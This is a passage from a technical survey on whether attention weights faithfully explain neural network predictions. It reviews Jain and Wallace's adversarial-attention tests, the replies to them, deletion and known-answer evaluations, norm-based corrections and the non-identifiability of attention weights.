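Lopardo and colleagues replaced such experiments with algebra, at the cost of a simpler model. Their one-layer classifier has no encoder beneath the attention. For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector $x_t$ of word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t\, W_v^\top w \;+\; \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\big[w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)\big]\, W_k^\top q$$

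Here $w$ holds the output parameters, $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $q$ is the query, and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the values. With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads.

The first term reflects the word's effect through its value, and the second its effect through its score. Changing the word's vector also changes its share of the average, which matters only if its value differs from the average value. Jain and Wallace removed this second path by holding the weights fixed. Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, so a word with almost no attention has almost no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains the correlations others had measured, but warn that the explanation may not hold for deeper models.

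The formula for gradient × input is simpler. With $e_t$ as the attention score before softmax,

$$s_t = \alpha_t\,\big[w \cdot v_t + e_t\; w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)\big]$$

This formula reveals a weakness in the importance measure itself. The scores 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, and so the same output, but gradient × input depends on the scores themselves. For "boring slow film", with values of −3, −1 and 0 and $w = 1$, the results are:

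| Word | Attention weight | Gradient × input, scores 2, 1, 0 | Gradient × input, scores 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.67 | −3.01 | −8.06 |
| slow | 0.24 | +0.06 | +3.09 |
| film | 0.09 | 0.00 | +2.02 |

Two models that treat the same review identically can receive quite different explanations, and a low correlation between attention and gradient × input may come from a flaw in either measure.

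LIME similarly depends on an arbitrary choice, the vector that represents the placeholder that replaces words. In Lopardo and colleagues' approximation, LIME's coefficient for a word compares the word's weighted value with the placeholder's, so a word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a coefficient near zero. The approximation closely matched five runs of LIME on a text of 99 tokens.

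The gradient and LIME formulas both contain the product $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$, but a heatmap shows only the first factor, $\alpha_t$. How well the heatmap ranks the words in this model therefore depends largely on how much the second factor, $w \cdot v_t$, varies between them. If all the values had effects of similar size, the heatmap would rank the words in nearly the same order as the product does.

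### Deletion tests on large language models

Serrano and Smith excluded multi-head attention and self-attention from their tests, so their results do not establish whether high weights mark important inputs in transformers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested several explanation methods on the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but took attention scores from the last layer only.

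In one test, researchers deleted tokens in order of importance, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. The table summarises the resulting curves, and a higher number means the answer changed after fewer deletions. IMDb and SST2 contain film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model | Dataset | Attention | Gradient × input | Random order |
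|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | IMDb | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Llama | SST2 | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| Llama | BoolQ | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| Mistral | IMDb | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.189 |
| Mistral | SST2 | 0.355 | 0.284 | 0.290 |
| Mistral | BoolQ | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.234 |

On film reviews, attention beat all four standard gradient methods in the study, including integrated gradients. Serrano and Smith found the reverse with recurrent models, although they ranked hidden states rather than input tokens. On BoolQ, the gradient methods did better than attention, which barely beat a random order with Llama.

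Huang and Chan don't explain why the results differ between the tasks. One possibility is that a single strong word often reveals a reviewer's opinion, so the last layer can still pick it out. To answer a question about a passage, the model has to match the question with the evidence, and it may do most of this in earlier layers, which the test leaves out.

### Tests with a known answer

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, did not need an importance measure because they constructed cases in which they knew where the answer came from. They gave a model a false text, such as one saying that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara, and asked where the headquarters are. Without the text, the model would answer "Newport". If it answers "Ankara", it must have used the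 text, and a good explanation should highlight "Ankara" there.

They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. To score a method, they took the reciprocal of the answer word's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth, and averaged it over the test cases. They used two methods based on attention:

- The standard method shows the weights of one head in the last layer, the one that contributes most to the answer.
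- MechLight, their own method, searches all the layers for the head that most favours the given answer over its rival ("Ankara" over "Newport") and shows that head's weights.

With one false text, the standard method did worst, with a mean score of 0.147. The median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for occlusion. With two conflicting texts, the mean score was 0.526 for MechLight and 0.162 for the standard method.

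Both methods display attention weights from a single head, so the gap between them comes from the choice of head. This suggests that some heads do mark the word the model copied, but a heatmap of the last layer often misses them. Using MechLight requires knowing the rival answer in advance, which is easy in a constructed test but harder in ordinary use. Its scores also fell on the longest texts, and with two long texts both attention methods tended to favour the earlier one, whichever the model had used.

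The known answer is a better standard than another importance measure, but it is incomplete. To copy "Ankara", a model also has to recognise the club's name and the word "headquarters". In a sample of failures on longer texts, the methods often highlighted names and descriptions next to the answer. Some of these words may have helped the model find the answer, but the score does not count them as correct.

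### Blocking attention between reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied which earlier steps a given step depends on in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main method, AttriCoT, deletes each earlier step from the text and measures how much less probable the later step becomes.

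Another method leaves the text unchanged and takes less computation, because it needs only one full run of the model. It sets the attention weights on a step's tokens to zero in one transformer block, then passes the changed output through a small network to estimate the new probabilities.

Each method was scored by deleting its top-ranked steps, up to 20 per cent of the earlier steps, and adding up the loss in log probability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored between 139 and 231 on four models. The better of two versions of the attention method scored between 58 and 111, even with the most favourable block. Asking a language model to rank the steps scored about the same as the attention method.

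The comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT, which ranks steps by deleting them, because the test also deletes steps. But the gap is large, plausibly because when one block can't attend to a step, the others still can, and hidden states at later positions already contain information from it. The experiment isn't a direct test of heatmaps, since it changes the weights instead of displaying them, but it shows that little of a step's influence passes through the attention weights of a single block.

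### A forecasting model without mixed inputs

Attention weights should mark important inputs more reliably if each attended vector represents only one input. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) describes such a model for measurements taken at irregular intervals, such as an intensive care patient's heart rate and laboratory results. For each variable, the model stores the latest value, the time since it was measured and the variable's recent slope. It then applies attention across the variables without first mixing them in an encoder.

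One paper reports verifying the faithfulness of its model's explanations with attention-erasure tests. Removing any useful data tends to hurt a forecast, so such a test supports the claim that high weights mark important inputs only if erasing heavily weighted variables hurts the forecast more than erasing others.

The design also limits what the weights can explain. The queries depend on which variables are involved, and the keys depend on how long ago each was measured and whether a measurement or slope exists. The measured values enter only through the attention values. Two patients with the same measurement times therefore get identical weights, even if one has a normal potassium level and the other a dangerous one. The forecast also adds the variable's latest value without passing it through attention, so the weights concern only the correction to that value.

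### What removal tests can get wrong

A removal test can reward a method for how many words it keeps rather than which ones. Huang and Chan found this flaw in a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, then measures how well the kept words preserve the model's output. On IMDb reviews with Llama, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 17 with attention. Random scores got a result of 0.132 and attention got 0.052, where higher is better.

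To correct for this, Huang and Chan rescaled every method's scores so that all methods kept the same expected share of words. Averaged over five datasets, attention then scored 0.493, gradient × input 0.504 and random scores 0.427. In the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words, attention scored 0.768 on average and random scores 0.779. That average is misleading because the BoolQ numbers are several times larger than most of the others. Attention beat random scores on three of the remaining four datasets.

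The results also varied by model. On Llama-3.1-70B, attention had the best average of any method in the tests that kept words and the second best in those that removed them. This is evidence against the idea that attention becomes less faithful as models grow, but the larger model had compressed parameters, which may have affected the comparison.

Another difficulty is that a transformer recomputes its attention weights after a word is removed. If "boring" is removed, the remaining words get new weights in every layer, so the output reflects both the missing word and the new weights. Huang and Chan therefore repeated the test with all the weights frozen at their original values. With the weights frozen, several methods consistently beat attention, and they conclude that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output.

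Freezing the weights, however, measures only what a word contributes through its content, not its influence on where the model attends. A word such as "not" might matter mostly by redirecting attention to other words, and the frozen test would then underestimate its importance.

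## Tests with alternative attention distributions

Besides removal tests, Jain and Wallace ran tests that left every word in place and changed only the attention weights. They reasoned that if a classifier would make the same prediction with its attention on quite different words, its original weights cannot explain that prediction.

Jain and Wallace's main example is a negative film review that contains "what a waste of time". The trained BiLSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They then found another set of weights that favours "was". When they put these weights into the network and kept everything else the same, the score was still 0.01. A heatmap of the new weights would suggest that "was" determined the score. They write that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible".

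The exclusivity argument holds that if very different weights produce the same output equally well, neither set can be the explanation. The argument depends on two assumptions, both of which critics have disputed: that any weights that reproduce the output count as a rival explanation, and that a good explanation has no rivals.

### Measuring the change in output and in attention

Jain and Wallace measure the change in output by the total variation distance (TVD) between two predictions:

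$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i}|$$

Here $\hat y_{1i}$ is the probability of class $i$ in the first prediction. If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the probability of "negative" falls from 0.99 to 0.98, and the TVD is 0.01.

For the change in attention, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

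$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha), \qquad \bar\alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln (p_t / q_t)$. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), when no word has weight under both distributions.

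In "boring slow film", the values −3, −1 and 0 gave a weighted average of −2.24. The table shows how much the weights can vary without changing that average.

| Values of the three words | boring | slow | film | Average | JSD from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 0 (original weights) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −2.24 | 0 |
| −3, −1, 0 (most different weights) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −2.24 | 0.11 |
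| −2.24 for every word | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.24 | 0.54 |

With the original values, "boring" always keeps at least 0.62 of the weight, because no other word has a value that negative. In the last row, every word has the same value, which could nearly happen if a recurrent encoder had copied the overall verdict into every hidden state. The weights then make no difference, and all the weight can be moved to "film". So whether an alternative distribution exists depends on the values as much as on the weights.

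### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

For their permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed and took the median TVD. For the review above, the median was 0.006. Shuffling does little if the weights are nearly equal, so they also looked at the largest weight in each text. For many texts with a large top weight, the model's output still showed almost no change.

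Shuffling finds rival distributions only by luck. In the adversarial search, they used an optimiser to look for $k$ distributions that differ as much as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and from each other:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

"Attention is not Explanation" limited the change in output to a total variation distance (TVD) of $\epsilon$, set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. For each text, it recorded the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) found between the original attention distribution and an alternative that kept the output within this limit. This divergence was often close to its maximum of 0.693. Very different alternatives were only slightly harder to find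 when the largest weight in the original distribution was high.

The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only distributions fairly similar to the original. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these hospital summaries are very reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction changes sharply if the model doesn't attend to them. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output. This may be because a negative prediction rests on the absence of such words, which a heatmap cannot show.

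The questions about CNN articles were also harder to manipulate by shuffling, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out. The adversarial search succeeded on a question about which minister visited a shop and saw cameras, but the original weights highlight one mention of the minister and the adversarial weights highlight another. The JSD depends on position, so it can be high even when a reader would take the same answer from both heatmaps.

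Jain and Wallace acknowledge two further limits. The network's own attention component might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and a prediction may have several good explanations. They argue that the model should then highlight all of them, but accept that others may settle for an explanation that is merely sufficient.

### Two replies from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation experiments but disputed the tests with alternative distributions. They argued that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, because they depend on jointly trained parameters. Jain and Wallace removed this dependence by choosing new weights directly, separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would produce them.

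The arithmetic explains why such a search has so much freedom. In a binary classifier, the score before its conversion into a probability is a single sum:

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

An alternative distribution must give the same weighted sum, and its weights must add up to one. For a review of 179 words, these conditions are two equations in 179 unknowns, so the weights can move in 177 independent directions until one of them reaches zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter say it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found such distributions.

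They also reply that attention provides one possible explanation rather than the only one. The final layer may be able to reach the same prediction in various ways, but training still produced one particular distribution.

Jain answered both points in a later joint talk with Wiegreffe, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that the attention component as a whole is the proper object of study, but asked why researchers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that several valid causes can exist, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. That is a good question, because calling attention "an explanation" is a weak claim if the term covers causes that could have produced the output but didn't.

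### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran four tests, using BiLSTM classifiers on six of Jain and Wallace's datasets. The first tested whether the models need attention. They trained a version that gives every hidden state the same weight and compared its F1 score with that of the model with learned attention. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

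| Dataset | Learned weights, F1 | Uniform weights, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On AG News, learned attention raised the F1 score by 0.004 over uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the AG News and hockey-or-baseball datasets from their later tests, but kept SST as a borderline case.

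This result weakens Jain and Wallace's findings on the two dropped datasets as evidence about attention in general, but it doesn't justify using attention heatmaps to explain predictions on those tasks. It also doesn't show that a model trained with attention doesn't depend on its attention weights, since the uniform model is a different network that may have learned to solve the task in another way. Attention matters more for some other tasks. Bastings and Filippova note that uniform weights make translation substantially worse.

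To measure how much attention varies by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their attention distributions with the original model's. On SST, the distributions stayed similar, so Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights there differ by much more than ordinary variation. On diabetes summaries with a negative label, the distributions already varied a great deal, which makes the adversarial result look less impressive.

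The diabetes result supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's case against the adversarial search, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the heatmaps. If retraining with a new seed moves the dark patches to other words, the heatmap at best describes one particular network and shouldn't be read as showing which words in a summary generally matter for the task.

### Training a model to attend elsewhere

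To answer their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole adversarial models instead of adjusting the weights text by text. The adversary $a$ has to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards attention that differs from the original model's. One set of parameters has to work for every text, so the adversary has much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search. For each dataset, the table shows the most accurate adversary with a mean JSD above 0.4 and the adversary with the highest mean JSD. Where two adversaries tied for the highest, the table gives the better F1.

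| Dataset | Original F1 | Accurate adversary: F1 | JSD | Most different adversary: F1 | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.645 | 0.693 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.693 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.811 | 0.653 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.888 | 0.691 |

On IMDB, an adversary whose attention weights had a JSD of 0.405 from the original model's, more than half of the maximum, classified reviews as well as the original. Another adversary reached a JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum, and still scored 0.888, above the 0.879 of the model with uniform weights. This is strong evidence for Jain and Wallace's main empirical claim, and it is not open to the objection that no trained model would produce such weights.

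On Diabetes, again an exception, the adversary's accuracy held up to a JSD of about 0.4 but fell from 0.775 to 0.645 at the maximum JSD, well below that of the uniform model. The model apparently has to attend to certain words to detect the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the change in attention. They had said in advance that a convex curve, on which attention can change a lot with little effect on the predictions, would favour Jain and Wallace. Most of the curves were convex, which they concede supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate and should make researchers hesitate to look for "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights. They also argue that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated the effect, because for a similar change in attention the text-by-text search altered the predictions much less than the trained adversaries did.

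For one review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. The original model and both alternatives predicted a positive review with a score above 0.998.

In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe gave two interpretations of a curve on which the predictions change quickly. It might support attention as a faithful explanation, because the weights resist manipulation, or it might not, because the differences in prediction are small in absolute terms and the variation between seeds is large.

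Another result from the same experiment supports attention as explanation. When $\lambda$ was 0, so that training rewarded only matching predictions, the mean JSD from the original weights was between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four datasets. Training produced very different weights only when it also rewarded the difference.

### Frozen weights as a guide for a simpler model

The remaining test checks whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately, without context, and forced it to average the words using fixed weights taken from elsewhere. The figures are F1 scores.

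| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple classifier scored higher with the original BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB, it scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, about the same as the full BiLSTM, and 0.700 with the adversarial weights, far below its score with uniform weights. This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence that trained attention is not arbitrary.

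The exception is anaemia, where the adversarial weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the uneven classes and the small number of informative words in these summaries, and note that this adversary was closer to the original than the others were. But its mean JSD was still 0.576, most of the way to the maximum, so two very different distributions worked equally well on this dataset. The diabetes comparison also needs some care, because that adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.690.

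It is unclear how much the test shows about faithfulness. The adversarial model on IMDB scored 0.905 with the same weights that worked poorly in the simple classifier. It evidently compensated by storing information about the whole review in the hidden states it attended to, which the simple classifier can't do. The adversarial model's weights are as much a part of its computation as the original weights are of the original model's.

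The test measures whether heavily weighted words are informative about the task. A person would probably find such words convincing too, so the test is closer to a measure of plausibility than Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest. It does refute the idea that trained attention falls on words at random, but it doesn't settle whether the BiLSTM relied on those words or on context stored in their hidden states.

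### What hand-altered weights can prove

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) places Jain and Wallace among researchers who dispute an explanation method by replacing the model it is supposed to explain. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Bibal and colleagues, calls manipulating the weights meaningless and says that the resulting model "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

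A network with altered attention weights can still be evidence about how the original works. Researchers often learn how a system works by putting it into a state it wouldn't reach on its own. Serrano and Smith's erasure tests also set trained weights to zero by hand, so rejecting all evidence from altered networks would mean rejecting their results too. It is fair to object, however, that the altered network isn't a second trained model with an explanation of its own.

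In a related kind of test, researchers reword a text and count it as a failure of the explanation method if the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't. Ju and colleagues argue that an equal prediction is a very weak sign of equal reasoning. With two classes, even random reasoning gives the same label half the time.

They demonstrated this with a model whose evidence they could observe. One part of the model selects about 20 per cent of the words in a film-review sentence, and the other part classifies the sentence from those words alone. They then replaced up to 10 per cent of the words with similar ones, looking for versions that kept the label but changed the selection. For 31.8 per cent of the sentences, they found a version for which the model selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same. When they replaced up to 20 per cent of the words, they found such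 a version for 50.5 per cent of the sentences.

In this model, very different explanations of the same label were all faithful, because the model had used different words. The same may be true of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries. Two networks that give every review the same label but attend to different words may work differently, and the existence of one doesn't make the other's heatmap wrong.

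Jacovi and Goldberg traced the dispute to assumptions of this kind. They argued that Jain and Wallace assume similar decisions come from similar reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism concerns what can be inferred from comparing whole models. Ju and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample to Jain and Wallace's assumption.

### Can attention weights be causes?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) raise a more radical objection in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They use the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, under which a causal explanation must include what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different. A researcher tests this by changing the cause and observing the effect. The change has to be surgical, meaning that it doesn't alter the effect by some other route. If A affects C both directly and through B, the researcher has to hold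 B fixed to learn about the direct link.

Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can change attention weights while holding all other relevant variables fixed, because the attention layer takes its input from a long series of earlier calculations. The experiments held only some of those variables fixed. They conclude that "attention weights alone cannot be used as causal explanations for model behavior". They think researchers should look for other types of explanation, such as those that give people a sense of understanding or those that use mathematics. An example of the mathematical type is using a graph to explain why no walk could cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once.

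The conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it seems mistaken for the one-layer classifier. That classifier's output depends on only two things that vary with the text, the attention weights and the hidden states. Jain and Wallace changed the weights and kept the hidden states fixed, so their intervention could affect the output only through the weights. As Wiegreffe and Pinter object, this cut the weights off from the parameters that normally produce them, but on Woodward's account an intervention is supposed to override a variable's usual causes.

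Attention weights alone do not explain a model's output, because the output also depends on the hidden states. For example, the effect of moving weight from "waste" to "was" depends on what the hidden states at those two positions contain. A heatmap that shows only the weights therefore cannot show how the output would change if the weights changed.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) also contradicts the claim that intervening on attention is impossible. It studies vision-language models that use intermediate visual steps before answering. The researchers removed these steps and changed only how the model's attention was spread over the image while it answered, keeping the total attention to the image fixed. This recovered some of the answers that the model had got right only with the intermediate steps. Even an ideal "oracle" distribution recovered just 49 to 60 per cent of them, so attention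 was only part of the cause.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers forced uniform attention on every head of 180 small transformers. This changed how the models handled unfamiliar inputs, in opposite directions depending on which kind of head they had. Uniform weights had barely affected the news classifiers of 2019, but that result does not hold for all transformers. Jain and Wiegreffe note, however, that later work found adversarial attention distributions for BERT as well.

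An unchanged output is harder to interpret in a transformer than in a one-layer classifier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that later parts of the network can partly compensate for disabled attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input. A head may have mattered for the original output even if disabling it changes little. The paper also warns that several accounts of what a component does can fit the same intervention result.

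### What exclusivity should require

A prediction can have more than one plausible explanation. Two heatmaps of the same review may both convince a reader, but testing this requires asking readers, and neither of the 2019 papers reports such a test. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that alternative distributions are no objection to using attention as a plausible explanation.

A faithful explanation has to identify what this model used. A second network that attends to other words doesn't count against it, because that network's weights describe a different computation. Different weights that give the same prediction in the same network, with the same hidden states, do count against some claims. They undermine the claim that the review was classified as negative because the attention was on "waste" and not on other words, but they don't undermine the claim that "waste" had the largest share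 of the average.

Alternative attention weights can also exist because a text contains more than one sufficient reason for the prediction. If a review includes both "boring" and "waste of time", either may be enough for a negative verdict, and an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete but not false. Exclusivity seems a fair requirement only for explanations presented as complete. Attention heatmaps look complete, however, because the weights always add up to one and so appear to divide all the credit among the words.

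Anyone making the stronger claim about a prediction can test it by changing the attention weights and rerunning the output layer. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, heatmaps would often pass this test for patients the model classed as diabetic but often fail it for other patients in the same dataset.

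## Why a weight can differ from an input's influence

Several parts of a network can make an input's attention weight differ from its influence on the output, and researchers have proposed corrections for most of them.

### Large weights on small values

In another version of the "boring slow film" example, the attention weights are the same as before, but the values are 0.1, 3 and −1. A positive total indicates a bad review.

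| Word | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| slow | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| film | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |

The total is 0.71, and nearly all of it comes from "slow". "Boring" has almost three times the weight of "slow" but contributes about a tenth as much, so a heatmap of the weights would shade "boring" darkest instead of "slow".

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that includes the values. They write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

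$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

The function $f$ turns a hidden state into a value and then applies the head's output matrix $W^O$. The measure is the norm (length) of each weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. For single numbers the norm is the absolute value, so the three words would get 0.07, 0.73 and 0.09.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT places a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads give this token very large weights even though it has no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. The norms support this suggestion. Across heads and passages, the separator's weight and the norm of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so high weights tended to coincide with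 short vectors, which largely cancelled them out. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words.

Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and norm. The attention weights had almost no relation to frequency. This may help explain why Dangal and Shakya achieved so little by raising attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. If GPT-2 and LLaMA give common words shorter vectors, as BERT does, the extra attention mostly multiplied short vectors.

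For ordinary words, correcting for norms usually matters less than the three-word example suggests. Within a head, the norms typically varied by about 22 per cent around their average, while attention weights in a long text can differ by a factor of hundreds. The correction will therefore often leave the top of a ranking unchanged, except where special tokens or punctuation are involved.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on German–English translation, where human annotators had marked which words correspond. They matched each target word with the source word that had the largest weight or the largest norm. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with norms. Two established word-alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. The weight and norm results came from matching source words with the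 target word that the decoder had just received as input. When source words were matched with the word it was about to output, the error rates in the best layers rose to 47.7 per cent for weights and 41.4 per cent for norms.

The norm still leaves out the direction of the vectors. If two words each have a weight of 0.5 and values of 3 and −3, both get a norm of 1.5, but they cancel out in the output. The norm also measures only what a head collects, which later layers may not use. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares raw and norm-adjusted weights as features for detecting invented passages in a model's output. For this use, the weights only need to be predictive, so they don't have to be interpreted directly.

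### Weights that the output does not determine

Even when the values are known, many sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that attention weights are not identifiable in long texts, meaning that a head's output does not determine them uniquely.

Let $T$ be a matrix with one row for each token, containing that token's transformed value $f(x_j)$. If the rows of $A$ are the attention distributions, the head's output is $AT$. Each row of $T$ has passed through a value vector with $d_v$ components, so at most $d_v$ of the rows can be independent of one another. In a text of $n$ tokens, with $n$ larger than $d_v$, there are therefore non-zero patterns $\tilde A$ for which

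$$\tilde A\, T = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (A + \tilde A)\,T = AT$$

These patterns form the null space of $T$, which has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. The new weights must also sum to one, which removes at most one more dimension. They can't be negative either, but softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a small enough change in any remaining direction is always possible. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least $512 - 64 - 1 = 447$ independent directions in which a head's weights can change without affecting anything the model computes afterwards.

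The three-word example has one-component values, so it has $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ such direction. Moving along it can change the weights to 0.065, 0.410 and 0.525, which keeps the weighted average at 0.71 but takes "boring" from the largest weight to the smallest.

Brunner and colleagues show that a head's weights can change while its entire output vector stays the same. This is a stronger result than Jain and Wallace's, whose adversarial search needed to preserve only the classifier's prediction. A model still computes exactly one set of weights for any given input, but the proof shows that part of this set makes no difference to the head's output, and a heatmap displays that part along with the rest.

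To remove it, Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as the raw weights minus their projection onto the null space:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{null}(T)}\, A$$

For "boring slow film", the effective weights are about 0.01, 0.21 and −0.07. Multiplying them by the values and summing still gives 0.71. They no longer sum to one, and one of them is negative, so they are not shares of an average. When each value has only one component, the effective weights are just the values scaled down, so they can differ greatly from the weights that the model computed.

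In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. Beyond that length, their correlation falls as the text grows. On the passages that Clark and colleagues had used, the effective weights showed neither the raw weights' peak on the separator in BERT's middle layers nor their sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. Norms and effective attention thus lead to similar conclusions about the separator. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that effective attention removes only weight that cancels out completely, whereas norms also reflect partial shrinking and work for texts of any length.

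Other work has tried to keep the weights a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines "efficient" attention weights, which are identifiable and still sum to one. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) changes the network instead, mainly by making the value vectors as long as the token embeddings and adding the heads' outputs rather than joining them end to end. Longer value vectors keep the weights identifiable for longer texts.

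### Hidden states that carry other words

Attention weights apply to hidden states rather than words, so if the hidden states are all nearly the same, changing the weights hardly changes the output.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that this is roughly the situation in recurrent classifiers. They used LSTM networks that read a text in one direction, and measured the similarity of the hidden states by their conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors:

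$$\mathrm{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar h)$$

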